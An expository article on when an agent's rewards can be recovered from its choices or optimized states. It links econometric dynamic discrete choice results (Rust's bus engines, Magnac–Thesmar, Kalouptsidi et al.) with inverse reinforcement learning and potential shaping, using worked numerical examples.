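# What econometric identification results say about recovering rewards from optimized states

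## The inference problem and the standard model

Reward inference is the attempt to work out an agent's goals from its actions or their results. Economists use it to learn what drivers, workers or firms care about and to predict how they would respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists use it to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. The observer usually has a record of the agent's choices, but sometimes has only an optimized state, which is a state of the world that those choices helped bring about. Examples include a fleet of buses with mostly fresh engines, or a vase still standing in a room that someone has walked through.

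Different aims can produce the same behaviour. An owner who replaces engines early may find breakdowns expensive, or may look further ahead than other owners. Econometricians have proved many results about when data can distinguish such explanations, mostly for the dynamic discrete choice model, in which a forward-looking agent picks one of a few actions each period. Machine learning researchers study nearly the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

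### An engine that is new or old

The simplest useful version of the model has one engine and one owner. Each period the engine is in one of two states x, new or old, and the owner takes one of two actions a, keep or replace. The reward r_a(x) is what the owner gains this period from action a in state x. Suppose keeping a new engine gives a reward of 0, keeping an old one gives −2 because it burns oil and breaks down, and replacing an engine of either age gives −5. The transition probabilities F_a give the chance of each next state after action a. If the owner keeps the engine, a new one becomes old next period with probability 1/2 and an old one stays old. If the owner replaces it, the engine is new next period. The discount factor β, here 0.9, is the weight the owner puts on next period's rewards relative to this period's.

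An owner who optimized exactly these rewards would do the same thing every time the engine was old, but real people don't. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, met this problem in the maintenance records of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, where engines had run anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles before replacement. Rust put the randomness inside the reward, because adding a random error to the owner's rule would mean that the owner strayed at random from a plan that is optimal by assumption. A taste shock is a part of the reward that the agent sees and the observer does not, such as a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly, or a workshop with every bay full. The owner still optimizes, but the choices look random to the observer, who can't see the shocks.

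Write v_a(x) for the reward from an action plus the prospects it leads to, leaving out this period's shock:

v_a(x) = r_a(x) + β Σ F_a(x′ | x) V(x′), summing over next states x′.

Here V(x), the value of state x, is the discounted reward the owner expects from x onward when choosing optimally. Each period the owner sees one shock ε_a for each action and takes the action with the largest v_a(x) + ε_a. The value of a state is the average of that maximum:

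V(x) = E max [v_a(x) + ε_a], taking the maximum over actions a.

This is the Bellman equation. V appears on both sides (inside v on the right), and because β is below 1, exactly one V solves it. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also called extreme value, with mean zero and unit scale, the average has a closed form, V(x) = log Σ exp v_a(x). The choice probability p_a(x), which is how often the owner chooses a in state x, then follows the logit formula, which machine learning calls softmax:

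p_a(x) = exp v_a(x) / Σ exp v_b(x), summing over all actions b.

It follows that the log of the odds of replacing, log [p_replace(x) / p_keep(x)], equals v_replace(x) − v_keep(x).

For the engine, the solution is V(new) = −12.37 and V(old) = −15.18, so a new engine is worth 2.80 more than an old one. Replacing an old engine costs 3 more today than keeping it but adds 0.9 × 2.80 = 2.52 in future value. The net gain from replacing is therefore −0.48, and the logit formula gives a 38% chance of replacement, compared with 2.3% when the engine is new. An owner with the same rewards and no concern for the future (β = 0) would replace an old engine in fewer than 5% of periods.

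### What unlimited data can settle

An observer who does not know the rewards records the engine's age and the owner's choice. After 100 periods with an old engine, the recorded replacement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points; after 10,000, half a point. More data reduce this estimation error, while identification concerns what would remain uncertain without it. A reward is identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and set identified if they only narrow it to several values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, begin from the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified.

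A second owner makes the point concrete. This one is myopic, with β = 0, and has different costs.

| | Patient owner, β = 0.9 | Myopic owner, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from keeping a new engine | 0 | 0 |
| Reward from keeping an old engine | −2 | −3.26 |
| Reward from replacing | −5 | −3.74 |
| Replaces an old engine | 38% | 38% |
| Replaces a new engine | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Replaces an old engine if engines age more slowly | 70% | 38% |

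As long as engines age as they do now, these two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same data, however many records we collect. Every other value of β gives another equivalent explanation. Replacing an engine leads to the same state whether the engine was old or new, so the gap in value between a new and an old engine must equal log [p_replace(old) / p_replace(new)], or 2.80, for any β. The data determine this gap, and β determines how much of it enters today's decision. The replacement cost is then 3.74 + 1.40β, and the extra cost of running an old engine is 3.26 − 1.40β. An observer who does not know β can therefore only set-identify each cost, but can point-identify their sum, which is 7.

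To recover even this much, the observer had to assume that replacement costs the same at any age and that keeping a new engine brings a reward of 0. Without these assumptions, there are four rewards to recover from two choice probabilities. In general, too, there are more rewards than choice probabilities.

The 0 is a normalization, a value the analyst sets because the data cannot determine it. Adding 10 to all four of the patient owner's rewards raises V by 100 in both states and changes no choice. Rust also normalized when he set the running cost of a fresh engine to zero and fixed the mean and variance of the shocks. Analysts often go further and fix the reward of one action in every state. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 survey of both literatures, Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model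 can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict future behaviour.

A counterfactual is a prediction of behaviour or welfare after rewards, actions or transition probabilities change. In the last row of the table, a better oil cuts the chance that a new engine ages from 1/2 to 1/10 per period. Because a replacement now lasts much longer, the patient owner replaces old engines 70% of the time. The myopic owner ignores the future, so he still replaces them 38% of the time.

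Such variation can also make the inference possible if it is already in the data. Suppose engines age at the slow rate in one garage and at the fast rate in another, where the roads are hilly. If the garage affects nothing else, comparing the two replacement rates shows whether the owner is patient. The assumption that a variable changes the agent's future prospects but not its present reward is called an exclusion restriction. It can be false, because old engines may burn more fuel on hills, in which case the comparison gives the wrong answer about patience.

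### Choices, sequences of states, and snapshots

The richest data record states and choices together. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual dataset as a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. The previous section assumed data of this kind throughout.

A less informative record lists the states in order but not the choices. Suppose an inspector notes the engine's age each month but never sees the workshop's records. When an old engine turns into a new one, the inspector can infer a replacement, because nothing else produces that change. When a new engine is still new the next month, the owner may have replaced it or it may not have aged. In the example, new engines stay new 51.2% of the time. An inspector who knows that half of all new engines age each period can use the extra 1.2 points to work out the 2.3% replacement rate. An inspector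 who doesn't know this could explain the same figure by an ageing rate of 48.8% and an owner who never replaces new engines. Recovering the missing choices therefore requires outside knowledge of how the state changes when the agent does nothing.

A snapshot is even less informative. If the process has been running for a long time, an inspector who visits once finds a new engine with probability 44%. Finding one is evidence against an owner who never replaces engines, but weak evidence about much else. Inspecting many identical owners on one day would not solve this, because it yields only the share of new engines, and there are two replacement rates to learn. An owner for whom old engines run just as well as new ones, and who replaces 28% of engines each period regardless of age, would produce the same 44% share. Any inference from a single state therefore requires assumptions to distinguish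 between these owners.

### What the observer has to assume

Six assumptions do the work in the standard model. Some methods relax one or another of them, usually by asking more of the rest.

1. The observer knows the transition probabilities, or can estimate them from the data.
2. The agent's beliefs about those probabilities are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Suppose the patient owner wrongly believes that engines age at the slow rate. An observer who assumes correct beliefs will then put the replacement cost at 6.5 and the extra cost of an old engine at 3.5, when the truth is 5 and 2.
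3. The observer knows the planner, meaning the rule that turns the agent's reward and beliefs into behaviour. The standard planner optimizes without mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how wrong this behavioural model can be before the inferred reward goes wrong too.
4. The observer knows the distribution of the taste shocks. A different distribution would turn the same 38% into a different gap between v_replace and v_keep. Rawat and Rust concede that the extreme value assumption is restrictive; its attraction is that it gives formulas where a normal distribution would need heavy computation.
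5. The observer knows the discount factor.
6. Some restriction holds on the reward itself. Either it follows a known formula with few unknown numbers in it, or the observer knows the reward of one action in each state.

The sixth can be traded against the second. Rawat and Rust point to a study of professional tennis in which the researchers could safely assume the reward (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and so could infer the servers' beliefs about their own serves.

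### Two routes to the same model

Operations researchers had long calculated the best time to replace a machine from its known costs. Rust noted in a footnote that his paper solves the "inverse" problem, inferring the objective from data on the engines and their replacements. He wanted to estimate the company's demand curve for engines, including at prices it had never faced. His method extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to agents who look ahead, and economists have since used it to estimate what would happen under different taxes, prices and regulations.

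Control theorists posed a related problem in 1964, but in machine learning the usual starting point is Russell (1998), a three-page abstract titled *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, followed with three algorithms. They wanted to help artificial agents learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimizing. They also reported that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of rewards, which they called degeneracy, and suggested heuristics for picking one.

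Later work in machine learning introduced randomness differently, by giving the agent a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading its choices over several actions. Economists find this an odd thing to want, but Kang proves that with the scales matched and the shocks centred at zero, the entropy bonus and the taste shocks yield the same Bellman equation and the same choice probabilities. The two models therefore cannot be told apart from data on states and actions, and a theorem about what can be inferred from choices in one literature holds in the other. Rawat and Rust find that the fields still differ in purpose, with econometricians mainly seeking counterfactual predictions and machine learning researchers mainly seeking agents that perform well.

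### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

An engineer who wants a machine to act like an expert can use imitation learning, which trains the machine to reproduce the expert's choices without inferring a reward. The equivalent in economics is a reduced-form model, which summarizes behaviour without explaining it. Both approaches avoid most of the assumptions above and can work well as long as conditions don't change.

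Rewards are worth estimating because conditions change. Engine prices at Rust's bus company had barely changed, so many different demand curves would have fit the small cluster of points available for a regression of replacements on price. Rawat and Rust give a larger example, Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. A team that included Rust estimated what Danish car owners care about, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide. Judging whether citizens would be better off requires an estimate of their rewards, which a model that only copies past behaviour doesn't provide.

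Machine learning researchers make the same case for robots. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a copied policy unusable, while the reward carries over. The agent's actual reward does carry over, but the one an algorithm recovers may not. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many rewards fit the same behaviour and can imply different behaviour when the transitions change. In the engine example, someone who copied the patient owner would keep replacing 38% of old engines after the better oil arrived, and someone who had inferred the myopic owner's reward would predict the same wrong figure.

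How much this matters depends on the use. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel behaviour models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that a copied policy is enough for prediction, but that a claim about what travellers care about needs a reward that is identified or shown to be stable across settings. Forecasting the effect of a toll or a road closure can require even more, because drivers who change route also change the traffic for everyone else.

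## Bus engines: what choices reveal about rewards

Both literatures still use Rust's bus study as a test problem. The study models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the Madison bus company and had more than 20 years' experience. Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 and a repair diary. Rust estimated the model on 8,156 monthly decisions to keep or replace an engine in the 104 newest buses.

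Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and $7,500 on a group built in 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Operating costs might explain this, but Rust had no data on them, let alone on how much Zurcher thought a breakdown cost in lost goodwill. Rust had to infer these costs from the replacements.

In the model, the state x is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus stays in its interval or moves up by one or, rarely, two. Leaving out the taste shocks, the rewards are

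r_keep(x) = −c(x)

r_replace(x) = −RC − c(0)

where c(x) is the monthly operating cost at mileage x, including the expected cost of breakdowns, and RC is the cost of a replacement. The c(0) appears because a replaced engine starts again at zero mileage.

Two restrictions make these rewards recoverable. The replacement cost RC does not depend on the mileage of the engine being replaced, and the operating cost at zero mileage, c(0), is zero. The second is a normalization, so the estimates show how operating costs rise with mileage but not their level.

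With c(x) a straight line and β = 0.9999, he estimated a replacement cost of 11.7 for the newer buses, in units set by the size of the taste shocks. The actual bill was $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810. For every 5,000 miles, monthly operating costs then rise by a little under $4 on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the 1975 buses. That would solve the puzzle, because an engine whose costs climb faster is worth replacing sooner. But this explanation depends on the restrictions on c(x) and β as well as on the records.

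### From choice probabilities to differences in value

Taking logs of the logit formula gives

log p_a(x) = v_a(x) − V(x).

Pick any action as a reference, call it J, and subtract its equation from the one for action a. V(x) drops out:

v_a(x) − v_J(x) = log p_a(x) − log p_J(x).

This is the Hotz–Miller inversion, which Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. It gives the left side, a difference in value that nobody can observe, from counts of choices alone. If Zurcher replaces 2% of the engines in some mileage interval, then v_replace − v_keep is log(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9. The observer can calculate this without knowing the reward or solving the Bellman equation.

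The inversion compares actions within one state, so it doesn't give the level of V(x) or split v_a(x) into this month's reward and future value. In Rust's model, the split is easy only at zero mileage. A new engine has the same future whether Zurcher keeps it or replaces it, so replacing it is worth exactly RC less than keeping it. With an RC of 11.7, he would replace a brand-new engine about once in 124,000 months. Rust had 3,864 monthly observations on the newer buses and no replacements near zero mileage, so he estimated RC by fitting a straight-line cost to worn engines and extending the line back to zero.

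### Counting the missing numbers

A model with A actions and X states has AX rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data give only (A−1)X independent numbers, which is X too few to determine the rewards. Rust's model has 180 rewards but only 90 replacement probabilities, which is 90 too few.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what the observer has to supply. Their Proposition 2 has two parts, which they prove for an agent who lives for two periods:

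1. Fix the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and the reference action's rewards now and values next period. Exactly one set of rewards for the other actions is then compatible with the observed choices.
2. Fix those same things at any other values, and again some set of rewards is compatible with the same choices. The data therefore cannot favour one starting point over another.

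Rust had already shown in 1994 that such models are not identified in general. Magnac and Thesmar's contribution was to measure the shortfall.

When the horizon is infinite, the reference action's future values follow from its rewards, and the result takes a compact form in Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. Write r_a, v_a, V and log p_a as lists with one entry per state, and F_a as the X-by-X table of transition probabilities. The definition of v_a gives r_a = v_a − βF_a V. The logit formula gives v_a = V + log p_a. Together,

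r_a = (I − βF_a)V + log p_a,

where I is the identity matrix. The same equation holds for the reference action J, and because β is below 1 it has a unique solution for V, namely (I − βF_J)^-1 (r_J − log p_J). Substituting that into the equation for action a gives

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)^-1 and b_a = log p_a − A_a log p_J.

An observer who knows β can compute A_a and b_a from the data, but the X entries of r_J remain free. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that any other restrictions that complete the model are equivalent to choosing r_J.

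Rust's restrictions supply exactly the 90 missing equations. Making the replacement reward equal in all 90 mileage intervals gives 89, and setting c(0) to zero gives one more.

A simpler version of the engine example makes the formula concrete. Let every engine the owner keeps be old next period and every engine the owner replaces be new, with β = 0.9. Leave the rewards at 0 for keeping a new engine, −2 for keeping an old one and −5 for replacing either. This owner replaces 20.2% of old engines and 3.3% of new ones. With replacement as the reference action, an observer can derive from those two percentages that

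r_keep(new) = 1.9 r_replace(new) − 0.9 r_replace(old) + 5

r_keep(old) = 0.9 r_replace(new) + 0.1 r_replace(old) + 3

and nothing else. There are two equations for four rewards.

The 5 and the 3 measure how much better it is to keep the engine now and replace it next period than to replace it in both periods. The advantage is 5 for a new engine and 3 for an old one. Either way the owner has a new engine after two periods, so all later rewards cancel. Magnac and Thesmar prove that comparisons of this kind are identified once β and the shock distribution are known, even if the reference action's rewards are not. If the owner were myopic, the data would identify the difference between the rewards of keeping and replacing in each state, but with a forward-looking owner they identify only differences between such plans.

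Economists often assume that one action is final, as when a company sells a bus and never deals with it again. Magnac and Thesmar show that economists can test this assumption against data, but that it does not narrow down the rewards.

### The same freedom as potential shaping

Machine learning researchers reached the same family of rewards while studying reward design. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how an engineer can add bonuses to a training reward to guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best. Their method, potential shaping, assigns each state x a number Φ(x), called its potential, and adds Φ(x) minus β times the expected potential of the next state to the reward. They proved that no other kind of bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, and they traced some well-known bugs in reward design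 to other kinds of bonuses.

To see why shaping doesn't change choices, suppose V solves the Bellman equation for the original reward, and guess that V + Φ solves it for the shaped reward. The shaping term subtracts the expected next Φ and the future value adds it back, so v_a(x) becomes v_a(x) + Φ(x). Every action in state x gains the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. V(x) also rises by Φ(x), which confirms the guess.

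The converse follows from the equation r_a = (I − βF_a)V + log p_a. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities, log p_a cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other, so the rewards differ by (I − βF_a)(V − V′), which is potential shaping with Φ = V − V′. The X numbers that econometricians found missing are therefore the X potentials. Kang states both directions as one theorem and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar in econometrics and to Cao and colleagues in machine learning.

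In the simplified engine example, take Φ(new) = 0 and Φ(old) = 10.

| | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 | −9 |
| Keep an old engine | −2 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = +1 | −1 |
| Replace a new engine | −5 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 | −5 |
| Replace an old engine | −5 | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = +10 | +5 |

Choices alone do not reveal even whether an owner would rather have a new engine or an old one. Both columns of rewards satisfy the two equations above, and both owners replace 20.2% of old engines and 3.3% of new ones. For the first owner, having a new engine is worth 1.8 more than having an old one. The second owner earns 5 by replacing an old engine, but values having an old engine 8.2 more than having a new one.

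Rust's first restriction rules out the second owner, whose reward for replacing the engine depends on the engine's age. This has to be an assumption, because the second owner behaves exactly as the first does.

The reward is even more ambiguous to an observer who sees only the best action in each state, and not how often the agent takes the others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies, of which potential shaping is only part. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best action the same, but in the logit model it would change the choice probabilities, provided the shocks stay the same size.

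### Why the shock distribution matters

That proviso is also an assumption. Zurcher would make the same choices if all his rewards and shocks were twice as large, so Rust had to normalize the variance of the shocks and needed the engine bill to get dollar figures.

The shape of the shock distribution matters as well as its scale, because it determines how the inversion converts percentages into differences in value. For the owner who replaces 20.2% of old engines, the implied value difference is −1.37 with extreme value shocks and −1.51 with normal shocks of the same variance. An observer who wrongly assumed normal shocks and applied Rust's two restrictions would recover a replacement cost of 4.80 instead of 5, and a running cost for an old engine of 1.82 instead of 2. The error is modest here, but more data would not reduce it, and both distributions fit the two percentages exactly.

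Magnac and Thesmar note that when the state takes finitely many values, the data cannot identify the distribution, even if the formula for the reward is known. The data contain only one percentage per action in each state, and a finite list of percentages does not determine the curve between them.

Other assumptions about the shocks can be tested. Rust assumed that they do not persist from month to month except through mileage, so last month's decision should not help predict this month's once mileage is known. He found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses, but clear evidence against it for the newer ones. He suspected that the cause was lasting differences between buses that his model left out. The $4 estimate comes from the newer group, so this result weakens his solution to the puzzle.

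### A false restriction that fits perfectly

The data can sometimes expose a false restriction, but not one that supplies exactly the missing numbers. For any r_J the analyst puts in, the formula r_a = A_a r_J + b_a returns a reward that reproduces the choice probabilities, whatever they are. If the analyst's r_J is wrong, the recovered reward is therefore wrong even though it fits the data perfectly.

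Suppose a worn engine fetches less as scrap, so replacing an old engine costs 6 while replacing a new one costs 5. The other rewards are 0 for keeping a new engine and −2 for keeping an old one, as before. This owner replaces 9.5% of old engines and 3.7% of new ones. An analyst who imposes Rust's restrictions will match both percentages exactly and report that replacing an engine costs 4.1 and running an old one costs 1. The estimated running cost is half the true one, and the estimated replacement cost is below both true ones.

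The premise is plausible. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that Rust's replacement costs may in principle have varied with mileage, through the labour of rebuilding an old engine or its resale price. Zurcher's workshop rebuilt engines itself, parts were the largest expense, and a badly worn engine may well have needed more of them. If replacement costs rose more steeply with mileage on the newer buses, Zurcher would have had a reason to replace their engines early even if operating costs rose no faster than on the 1975 buses.

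Rust tested a different assumption, that c(x) has a simple shape such as a straight line. When he let c(x) be any function, the model reproduced the observed replacement rate in every mileage interval. It did so equally well with β = 0 and with β = 0.9999, so the discount factor was not identified either. A straight line, which has nearly 90 fewer free parameters, did not fit significantly worse, and neither did the other curves he managed to estimate. These tests could have rejected the combination of a straight-line c(x) and a constant replacement cost. Passing them does not show that the replacement cost was constant, because a varying one with a suitably different c(x) would fit just as well.

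Rust based his choices partly on evidence from outside the data. Two of his curves fitted about equally well, but beyond 300,000 miles, where he had few observations, one implied a sharply rising replacement rate and the other a falling one. He showed the alternatives to Zurcher, who picked the curves that level off at 7 or 8% a month and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Such information can reveal things about rewards that more odometer readings cannot. Workshop invoices sorted by the old engine's mileage, for example, would have directly tested the assumption that replacement cost is constant.

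An unnoticed failure to identify the reward matters more for some questions than for others, because only some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data.

### Anchor actions in recent estimators

Recent methods can handle far larger problems than Rust's, which had 90 intervals, but those that aim to recover the reward itself still need a source for the missing numbers. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) assume that the analyst already knows the reward of an action in each state. This "anchor action" serves as the reference action J.

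Their method can train a neural network to estimate v_a(x) by minimizing the sum of two errors. The first measures how badly the implied choice probabilities predict the agent's choices. Minimizing this error alone would amount to imitation, and many functions minimize it equally well, because adding the same Φ(x) to v_a(x) for every action leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second error selects one of these functions by measuring how far the estimates violate the Bellman equation at the anchor action only. As in Proposition 2, choices fix the first part and the anchor fixes the second.

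The method avoids estimating transition probabilities, so it is practical when there are too many states to list. In simulated bus problems, some with very large state spaces, it matched or outperformed existing methods. These simulations test only the computation, because researchers who write the simulated rewards already know the anchor's true value. Kang and colleagues observe that the agent's optimal policy is the same whichever anchor reward the analyst picks. An arbitrary value is therefore enough to find a reward that explains the behaviour, but recovering the agent's actual costs requires the true value.

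Setting the reward of replacement to zero at every mileage does not limit which patterns of choice the model can represent, which is why Kang's lecture note calls this anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". But it also requires assuming that the reward of replacement does not vary with mileage. In the scrap-value example, that assumption is false and distorts the other rewards.

Another approach is to estimate only quantities that are the same for every reward in the family. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the log choice probability, log p_a(x), as a stand-in for the reward. It belongs to the family because shaping the true reward with Φ = −V produces it, and it requires no anchor. It does not represent the agent's actual costs, but an analyst can use it to correctly compare two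 policies in the environment that produced the data.

The reason is that shaping terms cancel along any path. Each period adds Φ(x) and subtracts β times the expected next Φ, which the following period adds back. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every policy that starts there gains the same amount. In the simplified engine example, with a new engine at the start and taste shocks left out, never replacing the engine has a total discounted reward of −18.0 and replacing every old engine has −23.7, a difference of 5.7. With log choice probabilities as the reward, the totals are −2.1 and −7.8, which also differ by 5.7.

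Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for such comparisons that remain valid when flexible machine learning methods estimate the choice and transition probabilities. For analysts who want a single reward, they generalize the anchor so that the analyst can fix the average reward under some reference policy instead of one action's reward in each state. In both cases, they assume a known discount factor and either extreme value shocks or the equivalent entropy bonus.

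## A firm entering and leaving a market: when a normalization changes the prediction

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to predict how a tax or subsidy would change the number of firms in a market. A firm's reward in these models usually has four parts. The firm pays an entry cost when it opens. While it operates, it earns variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with output) and pays a fixed cost every period. When it closes, it receives a scrap value for its land and equipment. Economists can often calculate variable profit from prices and quantities, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that data on costs and scrap values are extremely rare.

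Firms' choices cannot separate the three missing parts. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, derive this from Magnac and Thesmar's result and list how applied economists had dealt with it. The most common approach, which Aguirregabiria and Suzuki had also used in earlier papers, was to set the scrap value to zero. Others set the fixed cost to zero. Most called this a normalization and did not work out how it affected their estimates or predictions.

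### One firm, three sets of rewards

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the consequences with an invented firm that decides each period whether to be active. The state records whether the firm was active last period and whether demand is high, medium or low. Demand changes randomly, independently of what the firm does. The true entry cost is 9, the true scrap value is 10, the true fixed cost is 5.5, and β = 0.95. Variable profit is 13.5 when demand is high, 6 when it is medium and 0.17 when it is low. A new firm starts to earn this profit one period after paying the entry cost.

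An analyst knows the firm's choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the variable profits, and sets the reward for staying out of the market to zero. The analyst still needs one more assumption to identify the rewards. The table gives the true rewards and the estimates under each of the two usual assumptions.

| | True reward | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
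| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | −9 | +0.5 | −113.5 |
| Stay in, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Stay in, medium demand | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay in, low demand | −5.33 | −5.83 | 0.17 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 120 |

Both wrong columns equal the true one plus potential shaping. Let the potential be Φ if the firm was active last period and zero if it was not. Shaping then adds Φ to the reward for leaving, subtracts 0.95Φ from the reward for entering and adds 0.05Φ to the reward for staying in. Setting the scrap value to zero amounts to choosing Φ = −10, which cancels the true scrap value of 10. Setting the fixed cost to zero amounts to choosing Φ = 110, because 0.05Φ must then cancel the true fixed cost of 5.5.

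All three columns therefore imply the same behaviour. For example, entering now and leaving next period is worth −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5 at the true rewards, 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 with the scrap value set to zero, and −113.5 + 0.95 × 120 = 0.5 with the fixed cost set to zero.

The estimates are meaningful but mislabeled. As Aguirregabiria and Suzuki explain for a similar model, an "entry cost" estimated with a zero scrap value is the true entry cost minus what the firm can get back by leaving. Here that is 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so the analyst would conclude that firms are paid to enter. An "entry cost" estimated with a zero fixed cost includes every fixed cost the firm would pay if it stayed forever, which here adds 104.5.

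### Two subsidies that cost the same

Suppose the government wants to encourage entry. It could pay each entrant either 0.9 or 10% of the entry cost. Since the true entry cost is 9, the two policies are identical and have the same effects. An analyst using either wrong column would correctly predict the effects of the fixed payment but not those of the percentage payment.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9, all three columns | 10% subsidy, scrap value set to 0 | 10% subsidy, fixed cost set to 0 |
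|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Enters when demand is medium | 87.5% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Stays in when demand is medium | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in value for a firm outside the market, low demand | – | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The subsidy actually raises both entry and exit, because a firm that leaves can come back at a lower cost. The analyst who set the scrap value to zero gets every direction wrong. With an entry cost of −0.5, a 10% subsidy amounts to a tax of 0.05, so this analyst predicts slightly less entry and a small loss to the firm. For the analyst who set the fixed cost to zero, the same 10% is a payment of 11.35. Entering and then leaving now appears to earn 11.85 instead of 0.5, so this analyst predicts that the firm will do it repeatedly.

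The predicted effect has the wrong sign only because the firm in this example can, unusually, sell its assets for more than it paid to enter. If the scrap value were 5, the analyst who set it to zero would estimate an entry cost of 4.25. The predicted effect would then have the right sign, but the analyst would be modelling a subsidy less than half as large as the real one. That error might be more dangerous in practice, because nobody would have a reason to check an entry cost that is positive.

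### When a prediction does not depend on the missing reward

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove a theorem that separates the two subsidies. They call a counterfactual identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same predicted behaviour. The proof starts from the previous section's equation for the rewards that fit the data:

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a.

Only the reference action's rewards, r_J, are unknown. After a policy change, the same equation holds for the new rewards, which carry a tilde:

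r̃_a = Ã_a r̃_J + b̃_a.

Here b̃_a depends on the new choice probabilities, which are what the analyst wants to predict. Suppose that the policy turns each action's rewards into r̃_a = H_a r_a + g_a, where the analyst specifies the table of multipliers H_a and the list of additions g_a. For the 10% subsidy, H_active multiplies the entry rewards by 0.9 and leaves the others alone. Substituting and rearranging gives

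b̃_a = (H_a A_a − Ã_a H_J) r_J + H_a b_a + g_a − Ã_a g_J.

The only unknown on the right is r_J. The predicted behaviour is therefore identified if the term in brackets is zero for every action a other than J, that is, if

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J,

and the theorem shows that it is not identified otherwise. The full theorem also covers policies that mix the rewards of different actions or change them nonlinearly.

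Two rewards that fit the same data differ by potential shaping. The condition for a safe prediction is that they still differ by potential shaping after the policy change, possibly with a different potential. Checking this requires the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the rewards.

Parts of the theorem were already known. Aguirregabiria (2010) showed that behaviour is identified when known amounts are added to rewards in models with two actions and a finite horizon. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) extended this to infinite horizons, as did Norets and Tang (2014) in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*. Both pairs also proved that behaviour under new transition probabilities is generally not identified. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) extended these results to models with more actions and to environments that change over time.

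Norets and Tang found a similar difference between rewards and predictions when they dropped the assumption that the analyst knows the distribution of the taste shocks. In simulations of Rust's bus engine model, some rewards compatible with the choice probabilities were five times the true ones. At most mileages, predictions of behaviour after a policy change were much less sensitive to the shock distribution.

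### Changes that are safe

Adding a known amount to a reward is safe because it doesn't change the difference between any two candidate rewards. The amount can vary with the action and the state. In Duflo, Hanna and Ryan's study of teachers in rural India, for example, bonuses depended on how many classes the teachers taught. But the analyst has to know the amount before estimating the model. Any policy can be described afterwards as an addition to rewards, but the size of the addition for the 10% subsidy would depend on the entry cost, which is unidentified.

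The analyst must also know the amount in the model's units, which the taste shocks determine. When variable profit is available in dollars, they can estimate how strongly choices respond to a dollar. Rust had no such variable and used the engine bill to convert to dollars, so a fixed dollar increase in the price of an engine became a percentage change in his estimated replacement cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the response to a percentage increase in replacement costs is not identified if those costs may vary with mileage, so Rust's demand curve for engines depends on his assumption that they do not.

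Removing an action is also safe, as long as the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. Shaping applies to each action separately, so removing one leaves the others correctly shaped. Keane and Merlo, for example, asked how politicians' careers would change if they could not take private jobs after leaving Congress. Sometimes removing an action also removes states, and the analyst may then have to decide which state the firm moves to instead. This problem does not arise when the state records only the last action and variables that the agent cannot influence.

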